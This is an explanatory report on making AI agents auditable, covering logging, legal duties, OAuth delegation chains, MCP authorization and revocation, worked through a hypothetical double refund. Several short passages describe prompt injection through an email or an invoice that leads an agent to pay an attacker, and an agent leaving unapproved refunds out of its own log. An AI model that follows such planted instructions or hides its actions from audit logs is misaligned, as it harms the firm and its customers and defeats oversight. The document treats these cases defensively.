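A full entry for every step would be expensive and intrusive. Besanson's test for which kinds of action need explicit constraints also works fairly well for deciding what to record. An action needs no explicit constraints if undoing it causes no loss, no outside obligation applies to it, and errors in either direction are equally bad. Besanson applies the test to each kind of action separately, because a customer-service assistant might answer a general question and make a credit decision in the same conversation.

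When Dana's agent looks up the firm's public returns policy, the lookup meets all three conditions, so a short log line is enough. A refund meets none of them and needs the full entry, because getting the money back may require the customer's cooperation, the firm has accounting obligations, and paying twice is a different kind of mistake from refusing money the customer is owed.

Reading the invoice is harder to classify, because it changes nothing in the billing system but can still lead to a wrong payment. The firm could record which version of the invoice the sub-agent read and what amount it extracted, without copying the whole document.

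Shi and DiFranzo would also limit what each reader sees. Developers would get detailed records of runs and errors, while auditors would get policy versions, the scope of credentials and any overrides. A person affected by an action would see only that action, the claimed basis for it, the provider responsible and the available remedy. So the customer could learn why the firm wanted $180 back without reading anyone else's complaint. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and other ways to reduce exposure, but acknowledge they have not shown which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

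### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues want papers, benchmarks and software frameworks for agents to come with a short disclosure called an Auditability Card, modelled on model cards, the summaries that developers publish alongside AI models. The first five questions, one for each of the five properties, ask which actions the system records, which phases it records, which rules someone can check mechanically, how much of the responsibility chain is available, and what protects the record. The sixth asks what happens when logs are missing or have become detached from the work they describe.

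Their example is a partial card for Aegis, a program from the same research group that checks agents' tool calls before they run. According to the card, Aegis records each call's name, details, output, time and policy decision, and distinguishes allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls. The card also discloses that Aegis captures only part of the chain back to whoever delegated the task, and that it has no built-in way to recover from missing logs.

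If Dana's firm had filled in its card honestly, the card in place on the night of the double payment would have shown that the billing log contained no approvals. A manager who read it could have seen the problem months earlier. But a firm fills in its own card, which has no pass mark, and vague answers are easy to write. The card would be better if it included the measures, because "full delegation chain for 27 of 40 actions" is much more informative than "partial attribution".

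A card describes the records in general, but customers and auditors usually want to test a particular claim, such as "a person approves every refund above $100". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up to the original framework, provides a worksheet for testing such claims, which draws on the card's answers. Before anyone looks at the records, the firm must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each of them, and how to reach a verdict from those records.

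The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A single proven exception contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the firm needs evidence that its records captured every refund above $100 in the period and that each one had approval. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the auditor reports it as undecidable and names the record that would have settled it.

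### Rules that a program cannot check

The framework covers only rules that a program can apply to recorded fields. Nian and colleagues give an example of a rule it does not cover: an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. A job title and the name of a town may identify someone in one town but not in another, so no list of fields can settle in general whether a disclosure breaks the rule.

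A firm could replace this with a rule that a trained reviewer must sign off each email. A program can check for the sign-off, but a reviewer might approve an email that identifies the customer. The firm would then have a perfect record of compliance with a weaker rule. Similarly, Besanson writes that if the formal rules miss a class of harmful actions, the system is "auditable against the wrong specification".

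This also makes policy decidability easy to manipulate. Dana's firm could raise its score from 0.70 to 1.00 by deleting the three rules it can't check. Anyone comparing scores should therefore ask to see the rules too.

### When nothing is in the log

Phase coverage is defined by the phases that actually occurred, but the record may not show what those were. If the log shows no retry, the program may not have retried, or it may have retried without recording it. Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem, but suggest marking the start and end of each phase, which would help when a program stops partway through. But if the program never writes the start marker, the log looks the same as if the phase had not happened.

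Zhao shows that this limit applies to any method that relies on a single log written by the party under audit. Suppose an agent either makes two approved refunds in a day, or makes the same two and a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent made the third refund, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Signing the log does not help, because signatures protect only the entries that exist.

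The solution is a second record that the agent does not control. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, while the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its usual path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway record reveals the discrepancy, but the firm needs another record to find out which of these happened.

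The same caution applies to missing approvals. For another email in Zhao's case, the agent's log shows no approval, and the approval server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration. Someone may well have approved the email, so the auditor should return "undecidable" instead of reporting a violation. The auditor should also report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

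Mishra and Sharad reach a similar conclusion about their design, in which a gateway between agents and tools records each call. A gap in the record is informative only if every call within a defined scope has to pass through the gateway. The firm has to treat any route around the gateway as unknown. At Dana's firm, a gateway that handled only the agent's calls would miss the nightly job. The second record has to come from the billing program itself or from a checkpoint directly in front of it, where requests from the agent, the job and the clerks all arrive.

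## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Whether Dana's firm must keep such records depends on its industry and on what it uses the agent for. Most binding rules on logs predate AI agents, and most official documents about agents are advisory. None of the rules or documents below would guarantee that the firm could name both the person who authorised the second $180 payment and the program that made it.

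| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must log | How long they must keep it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems | Events that help people detect risks and monitor the system | At least six months | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST | US federal agencies; others by contract or choice | What happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved | A period the organisation sets | In force |
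| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Nobody | Nothing; it asks how agents should log their actions | No period | Draft for comment |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody | Nothing; it makes recommendations | No legal minimum | Advisory |
| Joint guidance from six cyber agencies | Nobody | Nothing; it makes recommendations | No legal minimum | Advisory |
| Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | US securities brokers and dealers | The terms and time of each customer order, and who entered it | Three years for order records | In force |
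| PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard | Firms that handle card data, through their contracts | User, type of event, time, outcome, origin and what it affected | 12 months | In force |
| Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law | US health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors | Activity in systems that hold electronic health information | Six years for required documentation; no express period for logs | In force |
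| Recommendation 22 of an Australian parliamentary committee | Nobody | Nothing specific | No period | Awaiting the government's response |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are mostly systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in a regulated product. An agent that settles invoice complaints would almost certainly not be high-risk, but it might be if the firm also let it decide which customers could pay in instalments.

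Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most systems the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a log could satisfy Article 12 without naming anyone. Logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. If a similar list had applied to payments, the log at Dana's firm would have had to include the approver's name.

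Article 19 covers the provider, roughly the company that develops the system, and Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If a supplier runs the agent on its own servers, the deployer may control few of the logs and will need a contract that gives it access to the rest.

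Six months is also short for a payment dispute. Tax and company law usually require firms to keep accounting records for years, so Dana's firm will probably have both $180 payments in its accounts for that long. But if an annual audit found the duplicate eight months later, the firm could already have deleted the log of the agent's run.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk duties, which would have started on 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing whether systems comply were late, and these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

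The postponement covers the three sections of the Act that contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, as the amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also gives the 2027 date for the listed uses. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design.

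### NIST's controls and its plans for agents

US federal agencies must choose their security controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, starting from a low, moderate or high baseline based on how much harm a failure could do. Private firms often adopt the catalogue too, sometimes because a government contract requires it.

Control AU-3 lists what an audit record must contain, including the identity of the people, "subjects" or other entities involved. An entry that names only the billing service account arguably meets the identity requirement, even if the agent and the nightly job both use that account.

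Two other controls would fill much of the gap. IA-2 requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely and link that identity to any process acting for the user, so a record of the agent's refund should lead back to Dana. IA-9 requires the organisation to uniquely identify the services and applications it selects, which could distinguish the agent from the nightly job. All three baselines include IA-2 but omit IA-9. An agency could therefore meet the strictest baseline and still not know which of two programs had sent a payment.

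AU-10 concerns non-repudiation, meaning evidence so strong that a person cannot credibly deny an action taken by them or by a process working on their behalf. Only the high baseline includes this control, and the organisation chooses which actions it covers, so it would apply to refunds only if the organisation included them.

The catalogue also leaves the retention period to the organisation. A 2021 White House memorandum, M-21-31, required federal agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in readily searchable storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage.

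NIST adapts its catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system through overlays, which add, remove or adjust controls. In August 2025 it proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. An agent overlay could help considerably just by adding IA-9, the control for identifying and authenticating services.

In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues start with the more basic problem of how to apply identity standards to agents at all. They also ask how to get agents to keep verifiable, tamper-proof logs of what they do and what they intend. Logging intent is the more doubtful part. An agent can state what it means to do, but that statement has the same weakness as its report of what it did. Tamper-proofing would protect the statement from later changes without making it true.

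The proposed project is more promising. Besides linking agents to specific users, Booth and colleagues want to link each action to the agent's own identity and track where the agent's prompts and data came from. For the first refund, this could show that the refund agent acted for Dana after reading a particular invoice. They plan to build on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a user give software limited permission to act for them. The first phase would cover agents within a business but not outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would not address how to identify a customer's own agent if one had demanded the refund.

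NIST's *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents* (2026) invited comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026. NIST plans a practice guide with example implementations, which would be voluntary for private firms. Later in February 2026, NIST also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative does not require firms to keep logs either.

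### Advice from Singapore and six cyber agencies

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. At Dana's firm, the agent would then stop using the billing service account. The nightly job, which is not an agent, could keep using it. If no other program used the account, any entry under its name would have to come from the job.

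The other main piece of 2026 guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) listed "accountability gaps" and agents gaining excessive privileges among the new risks when it announced the guidance. TechInformed reports that the US National Security Agency identifies five risk areas: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

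Following the agencies' advice to keep AI agents from writing to logs would make Dana's billing log better evidence, but the log would still lack a record of approval. The guidance has no legal force of its own, although a court or regulator could consider it when deciding whether a firm had been careful enough.

### Rules that already ask for names

SEC Rule 17a-3, which long predates AI agents, requires a securities broker to record who was responsible for a customer's account and who else entered or accepted each order. If the customer entered the order electronically, the broker notes that instead. The rule therefore allows for software, but it is written as if either the customer or someone at the broker placed every order. Neither description fits well when an AI agent chooses the details of a trade on an employee's vague instruction.

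Under Rule 17a-4, brokers can keep these records in storage that prevents anyone from rewriting or erasing them, or they can keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The audit trail must identify the individual who made each change, "if applicable". A broker could reasonably read those two words as waiving this requirement for changes that a program made on its own schedule, which would be the hardest kind to explain at Dana's firm.

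The payment-card standard is the most likely of these rules to bind Dana's firm, assuming the refund went to a card. Card companies founded the body that writes it, and merchants must follow it under their contracts with banks and card networks. It allows shared logins only as an exception, and every action must still be traceable to an individual. But the limits on sharing mainly concern logins that people use, so they may not stop two programs from using one service account. The standard also covers only systems that handle card data or could affect its security, so a firm that has a payment company handle card numbers may have very few systems in scope.

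The HIPAA Security Rule requires a unique name or number for each user, and a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. If the customer's invoice were a hospital bill, the firm would have to record the sub-agent's reading of it as well as the payment. If the sub-agent used Dana's login, the record would wrongly show that Dana opened the bill. The rule does not list the fields a log needs. Many organisations keep logs for six years because the rule sets that period for required documentation, but the rule doesn't expressly apply it to logs.

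### The Australian proposal

Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence addressed liability for agents' actions in its final report of 24 November 2026. Recommendation 22 is that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible, according to Neely (2026), *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*. None of the report's more than 40 recommendations is law yet (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*), and the government still has to consider them.

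Neely concludes that since the agent is never the party on trial, the quality of a firm's records is the firm's own problem. This is partly right, because a firm that wants its $180 back will have to show that it paid twice, and an agent's chat log is poor evidence of that. But a court can hold a company liable without learning which employee or program was at fault. If the agent had underpaid the customer, the firm would owe the difference whoever made the mistake. The firm needs to know who or what made the mistake for other reasons, such as fixing the right program and not blaming Dana for a payment Dana never saw.

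Neely also describes a submission to the committee from the company ValiDATA AI, which lists five things that should be in place before an agent acts: identity, authority, constraints, evidence and recourse. Evidence means a record of what someone asked for, what the agent did and on what basis. Neely considers a chat log enough for an agent that books meetings, and would require all five only when an agent spends money, commits the business to something or advises a customer. That threshold is sensible, and a $180 refund clearly meets it.

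### Testing the rules on the second payment

Suppose each instrument applied to Dana's firm, and the firm did only what that instrument required or recommended. Suppose also that the nightly job made the second payment and, unless something prevented it, shared the billing service account with the agent.

| Instrument | Could the firm name who authorised the payment? | Could it name the program that made it? |
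|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not necessarily, since the log needs no approver | No, unless the job counted as part of the AI system |
| SP 800-53, high baseline | Dana for the agent's refund, but possibly nobody for the job's | Only if the firm added IA-9 or gave each program its own account |
| NIST concept paper | This is an aim, with nothing yet to comply with | The same |
| Singapore's framework | The person or department behind the agent, but not necessarily the approver | Yes, by elimination, if only the job still used the account |
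| Six agencies' guidance | Only if the firm also recorded approvals | Only if the firm also separated the accounts |
| SEC rules | Whoever entered an order, but not necessarily whoever approved it | Not necessarily |
| Payment-card standard | The person behind a user's login, but not necessarily the approver | Possibly only the shared account |
| HIPAA Security Rule | The user who opened the bill, but not necessarily the approver | Not necessarily |
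| Australian recommendation | No, although the firm would be liable | No |

The binding rules cover who performed an action better than who permitted it. The first refund doesn't show this difference because Dana both requested and approved it. If a supervisor had approved it, a log that met IA-2 would still link the agent to Dana, but the supervisor's name might not appear anywhere.

An accurate log of the second payment might contain no person's name, because nobody started the job that night. The firm could then name the developer who wrote the job or the manager who let it run, but neither approved this refund. None of these instruments settles whether Dana's approval covered the resubmission.

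To pass the test, a firm could combine the stronger provisions by giving every program its own identity under IA-9, linking agents to their users under IA-2, putting refunds on its AU-10 list, and keeping the agent's logs for as long as the matching accounting records. It would also have to add a reference to the approval behind each payment, which none of the binding rules here expressly requires for a refund.

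## Giving every actor an identity and recording who delegated what

The billing program can log both the person who authorised a payment and the program that made it only if the request includes both identities. Whether it does depends on how the firm logs its agent in. The three common arrangements would each leave different lines in the billing log at Dana's firm. The table assumes that the nightly job made the second payment, at 11:30 p.m.

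| Arrangement | First refund | Second payment | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent and the job share a service account | `15:14 refund $180 by billing-service` | `23:30 refund $180 by billing-service` | Which program sent each request, and for whom |
| The agent acts as Dana | `15:14 refund $180 by dana` | `23:30 refund $180 by billing-service` | That an agent sent the first request |
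| The agent and the job have their own identities, and the agent acts on Dana's behalf | `15:14 refund $180 by refund-agent for dana` | `23:30 refund $180 by retry-job` | Whether Dana approved the amount, and whether the second payment repeats the first |

If the agent acts as Dana instead of using a shared account, the log contains a person's name and the two payments look different, but the name can mislead, as with any borrowed login. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, because whoever receives the request can't distinguish the agent from Dana. AWS treated Kiro in roughly this way, according to the *Financial Times*. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the request shows that it is acting for Dana.

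Delegation may still be fairly rare. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites estimates that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared keys. Baron's survey put the share using separate identities higher, at 36%, but neither identity estimate measures how many of these organisations also record the person the agent is acting for.

### Delegation step by step

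*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, is an internet standard that gives programs a way to pass on and record delegated authority. It relies on tokens, which are small, usually signed files that a program presents to show whom it is acting for and what it may do. An authorization server, normally part of the firm's login system, issues them. For the reading of the invoice, the exchange could work like this:

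1. Dana logs in, and the server issues a token with Dana as its subject. A field called `may_act` can name the refund agent as a program that may act for Dana.
2. The agent sends the server Dana's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also states which permissions it wants and where it will use them.
3. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one. Dana is still the subject, and the agent appears in a field called `act`, short for actor. This token covers only the reading of invoices, and the agent can use it only to call its sub-agent, the invoice reader.
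4. The invoice reader exchanges that token, together with its own, for one that the invoice store will accept.

The last token would look roughly like this, without the technical fields and with the expiry as a clock time:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "invoice-store",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": "3:15 p.m.",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
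  }
}
```

Here `sub` is the subject, `aud` is the system that should accept the token, `scope` lists the permissions and `exp` is the expiry. The outer `act` names the current actor, the invoice reader. The `act` nested inside it names the refund agent, which acted earlier. Each further handoff would add another layer, and the earliest actor would remain the most deeply nested.

For the refund, the agent needs a separate token, with the billing program as the audience and a scope such as `refunds:create`. The invoice reader doesn't appear in this token because it has no part in the call, so the two tokens don't show that the agent based the refund on the invoice reader's output.

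A developer can also lose the record of delegation by accident, because the actor token is optional and an exchange without one can only produce impersonation. If the agent's developer left the token out, the refund could still go through, but the billing log would show only Dana.

Even a correct token may be vague about the task. The scope `refunds:create` covers both a $180 refund to this customer and a $900 refund to someone else. Surapani and colleagues point to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which adds details of a particular transaction, such as an invoice number and a maximum amount. But these details wouldn't prove that Dana approved the refund, since the server can issue the token before Dana has seen an amount.

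### What the earlier actors count for

The standard requires the invoice store to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". So if the firm had suspended the refund agent but not the invoice reader, the invoice store could not refuse the request just because the refund agent appeared in the chain. The firm would have to stop the refund agent from getting tokens.

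The names of earlier actors are still useful in an investigation, if they are reliable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain over several exchanges. One server may keep the whole history while another drops part of it. An agent that exchanges its token twice, perhaps to narrow its permissions, can also appear twice, so the number of layers may not match the number of participants.

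Prasad and colleagues propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses and whether the chain is only declared or also verified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to write the actor field across token types and to classify the actors. A log could then show whether `refund-agent` is an AI agent or a script with a misleading name. Both are individual proposals rather than adopted standards, so for now a firm should test how its own server handles a chain of three or four actors.

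### Five layers of authority

A chain of names doesn't establish how much authority each participant should have. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers:

| Layer | Principal | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person who makes the request, or whose data it concerns | Dana and the customer |
| 1 | The organisation that sets up and runs the agent | The firm |
| 2 | The main agent, which plans the task | The refund agent |
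| 3 | Sub-agents | The invoice reader |
| 4 | Tools and the systems behind them | The invoice store and the billing program |

In this model, legitimate authority starts with the person in layer 0. That suits someone who uses an agent for their own affairs, but Dana can refund the firm's money only because the firm allows it. Surapani and colleagues partly account for this, since the organisation in layer 1 can prohibit what a user requests. The nightly job is harder to place because it is not an agent and its authority comes directly from the firm, without a request from anyone in layer 0 that night.

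The model's main rule is that authority can shrink but not grow as it passes down. If P is a principal's set of permissions on this task, then P(invoice reader) ⊆ P(refund agent) ⊆ P(Dana). Suppose Dana can read invoices and request refunds for any customer. The refund agent should get access to one customer's invoice and permission for one refund of up to $180, and the invoice reader should only be able to read that invoice. If the invoice reader malfunctions, it can then misreport or leak that invoice but can't pay anyone.

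Surapani and colleagues rate OAuth as not covering this rule. That is a little harsh, because a server can issue a narrower token at every exchange, and Jones and colleagues mention this use. But the standard leaves it to each server's policy. Biscuit tokens, an alternative format, provide a stronger guarantee because anything a holder adds before passing the token on can only narrow its permissions.

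The rule is harder to check when services name their permissions differently. If the firm's system grants `refunds:create` and another service uses `payments.write`, a program can't determine from the names which permission is narrower. Otsuka and colleagues identify this lack of a shared vocabulary as one of the main obstacles to enforcing the rule along a chain.

### The confused deputy

A program with legitimate authority can use it on behalf of the wrong party, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an attacker's request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment system can check who is calling,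 but it can't detect that the request came from an email.

If the main agent's own authority had been read-only, the shrinking rule would have prevented this payment, because the agent could not have given the sub-agent more authority than it had. The rule would help less at Dana's firm. Suppose the customer's invoice contains hidden instructions to send a refund to a different bank account. The invoice reader can't pay anyone, but it can include the instructions in its summary, and the refund agent, which may issue refunds, might follow them. Nobody's authority would have grown, and the billing log would show a normal refund by the agent for Dana.

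Surapani and colleagues therefore keep separate records of who passed authority to whom and of where the content came from. An investigator would need the content record to find the hidden text. A token limited to $180 and the customer's original payment method would reduce the possible damage, provided the billing program checked those limits when the agent attempted the refund.

### The attribution gap

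Some requests come with a valid credential but can't be traced to a task that a person authorised. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap, and consider such requests more dangerous than ones with no credential because they look legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity company, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that about three-quarters of deployments may lack this kind of accountability.

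That inference goes too far, because the remaining 72% includes organisations that can trace actions in most but not all of their systems. That may be why respondents to Baron's survey were more confident about tracing. A firm with one untraceable system still has a serious problem if that system makes payments.

Even in the best of the three log arrangements, the entry for the second $180 payment, `retry-job`, names no person. In the terms of the token exchange standard, the job acts on its own behalf, so its token should have the job as the subject and no actor. Adding Dana's name would be wrong, but the firm can register a person or team as the job's owner.

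### Identities for programs and agents

Token exchange also requires the agent, the invoice reader and the job to prove which programs they are. A stored password is weak proof, because anyone who copies it can use it. Many firms instead use workload identities, each of which belongs to a particular running program. SPIFFE is the main standard for these. Otsuka and colleagues describe how its accompanying software, SPIRE, checks details of the program requesting an identity, including the user account it runs under and a fingerprint of its software. If these match what the firm registered for the nightly job, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential in the job's name. Another program on the same machine can't get that credential simply by asking. The payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production.

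Registering an owner for every program is a big task. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the ratio of machine identities to human ones at more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a firm with 200 employees would have over 16,000 machine identities that need owners. The firm could sensibly start with the ones that can move money.

A workload identity shows which process is running, but this explains less about an agent than about a conventional program, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions and tools. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, adds fields for these. Its sample token, for an email assistant, identifies the running copy of the agent, the model and its version, the supplier, the user who delegated the task and its purpose. The token lasts 24 hours and lets the assistant read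 and draft emails and view a calendar. If a supplier had changed the model the day before the double payment, an investigator could see the new version in fields like these.

An agent can also gain new powers without any change to its model or code. If the firm adds a payment tool to an agent that it approved only for reading invoices, the risk changes even though the agent's identity doesn't. Surapani and colleagues want such additions to require new approval. They also advise retiring old identities instead of deleting them, so that investigators can still tell which agent an old log entry refers to.

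### Tokens that the user signs

With token exchange, the firm's server certifies the delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user sign it too. The design uses three tokens. An ordinary ID token identifies the user, and an agent-ID token describes the agent, with as much detail about its limits as the service needs. The user signs the third, a new delegation token that refers to the other two. This token states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can include an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

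For the refund, a delegation token with Dana's signature would be better evidence than a server's statement that Dana had logged in. But the signature would prove only that someone used Dana's key, which is weaker than South and colleagues' claim that it ensures the user "knowingly granted" the listed privileges. Dana might have clicked through the permissions without reading them, and South and colleagues also warn that people who get too many permission requests stop reviewing them properly.

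The limits in the token also need to be precise. "Sort out this complaint" is a natural instruction, but it could mean an apology or a full refund. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate such an instruction into structured permissions, which the user then corrects and approves. Dana might see "read this invoice; make one refund of up to $180 to the original card". Dana's review matters because South and colleagues leave open how reliably a model can translate instructions. They also recommend basing the permissions mainly on the data and tools an agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even if someone tricks the model.

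### Enterprise-managed authorization in MCP

An agent may need access to dozens of tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the common standard for connecting agents to them. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol, and Claude's directory alone lists more than 950, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Under MCP's standard login method, every employee must authorise each server separately. The firm has no central control over what they connect, and an employee could link a personal account to a work tool.

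In June 2026, the Model Context Protocol project declared a centralised alternative stable. With enterprise-managed authorization, an administrator decides which groups of employees can use which servers. Documentation on pkg.go.dev, which hosts reference pages for the Go programming language, breaks the process into three steps:

1. Dana logs in through the firm's identity provider and receives an ID token.
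2. Dana's AI application exchanges this token for an intermediate one, called an ID-JAG, at the identity provider.
3. The application exchanges the ID-JAG for an access token to the MCP server.

Dana never sees a consent screen for the individual server. If Dana moves to another department, an administrator can change Dana's group in one place, and the identity provider will stop approving new access.

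Okta was the first identity provider to support the system, and Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code were among the first applications. The system is never on by default, according to the extensions page of the Model Context Protocol documentation. A separate extension covers programs that run with no user present, which would suit the nightly job. The ID-JAG format comes from an internet draft by Parecki and others, so its details could still change.

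The project promises "one auditable trail across every connector", but this trail covers only decisions about access. It could show that Dana's application had permission to use the billing server that afternoon, but not that the agent requested a refund. As described, the three steps start from Dana's ID token and include no actor token for the agent. The final token may identify the application, but the firm should check whether it also distinguishes the refund agent from Dana and from the invoice reader.

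Otsuka and colleagues also point out that once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it can use every tool there, and its calls carry no verifiable reference to the consent behind them. Enterprise-managed authorization has become stable since they wrote, but its central control over which servers Dana can reach doesn't solve this problem. A firm that puts invoice lookups and refunds on one server still has to restrict each tool separately.

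### Tasks that outlast the login

Suppose the customer takes a day to answer a question from the agent. By then, Dana has gone home and the token has expired. The token exchange standard allows a server to issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to get new tokens while Dana is away. This lets the task continue, but it also keeps Dana's authority active overnight.

With a method called CIBA, the identity provider would send a request to Dana's phone and issue a token only if Dana accepts. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents that act constantly. But the firm already requires a person's approval for refunds above $100, so a phone prompt would add little work there.

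MCP has a feature for long jobs called Tasks. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) explains that the server gives the application a lasting identifier, which the application can use to reconnect after a crash and collect the result. The firm still has to decide whether permission granted earlier is sufficient for a later action.

A token can also stay valid after its task is done. If the agent's refund token were valid for an hour, the agent could send another $180 request at 3:40 p.m., after Dana had closed the complaint. The billing program would receive a valid token with Dana as the subject. A single-use token would stop this duplicate, but it wouldn't stop the nightly job, which has its own identity.

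### Revocation in mid-task

Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the firm revokes Dana's token, the tokens that the agent and invoice reader derived from it may still work. Suppose the agent exchanges Dana's token at 2:59 p.m. for one that lasts an hour, and the firm revokes Dana's at 3:00 because someone may have stolen it. At 3:58, the invoice reader exchanges the agent's token for another one-hour token. Unless the server checks for the revocation, the invoice reader can keep working until 4:58, almost two hours after the firm thought it had cut off access.

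Shorter token lifetimes limit the damage, and one example token in the standard lasts a minute. The server can also prevent a new token from outlasting the one it came from. Otsuka and colleagues describe a third option, which is to keep the real credentials in a vault and give the agent only a reference to them. If the vault makes each call for the agent, the firm can cut off access by cancelling the reference.

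None of this cancels work that the agent has already handed over. If the first refund appeared to fail and was waiting in the retry queue, the nightly job would send it under its own authority, even if the firm had revoked every token connected with Dana. Before paying, the job would need to check whether the original delegation was still valid. Surapani and colleagues list pending calls among the unsolved parts of revocation.

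### One request for several people

A token has one subject and a single chain of nested actors, so it doesn't suit an agent that combines work from several people. Suppose Dana and another clerk each ask for a refund, and the agent sends both to the billing program in one batch. If the token names Dana, the log wrongly attributes the other clerk's refund to her. If it names only the agent, neither refund can be traced to a person.

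Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that delegations can merge, but don't work out how to record the merger. The simplest solution is for the agent to make a separate request for each person, using that person's token. If the billing program accepts only batches, each item should carry its own delegation identifier, of the kind Mishra and Sharad require, and the billing program should use it to check the item against the permissions of the clerk who requested it. Otherwise, a clerk with no authority to make refunds could get one through by having the agent add it to Dana's batch.

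### Chains that cross organisations

The refund probably also goes through a payment company, which has no particular reason to trust tokens from the firm's server. The draft standard *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell and Parecki, 2026) describes a way to carry the identities from one organization's systems to another's. The agent exchanges its token at the firm's own server for a grant addressed to the payment company. The payment company's server checks the grant and issues its own token.

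The two companies still have to agree on what the permissions mean, how quickly one must tell the other about a revocation, and how much of the chain to share. The payment company needs to know that the firm authorised the refund, but it may not need a clerk's name. Jones and colleagues allow tokens to contain a pseudonym instead. The firm could send a code in place of Dana's name, but it would have to keep the key linking the two for as long as either company might dispute the payment.

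## Following one task across people, agents and programs

Tokens can show who sent a request and for whom, but they don't link the requests that belong to one task. Dana's complaint involves an instruction, several calls to a language model, a reading of the invoice, an approval and a refund. At least four programs handle some part of it. Distributed tracing connects their records through an identifier that the first program gives the task and every later program passes on.

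### How the identifier travels

For the first refund, tracing would work like this:

1. Dana submits the complaint in the support application. The application generates a random trace identifier and starts the first span, which has its own identifier.
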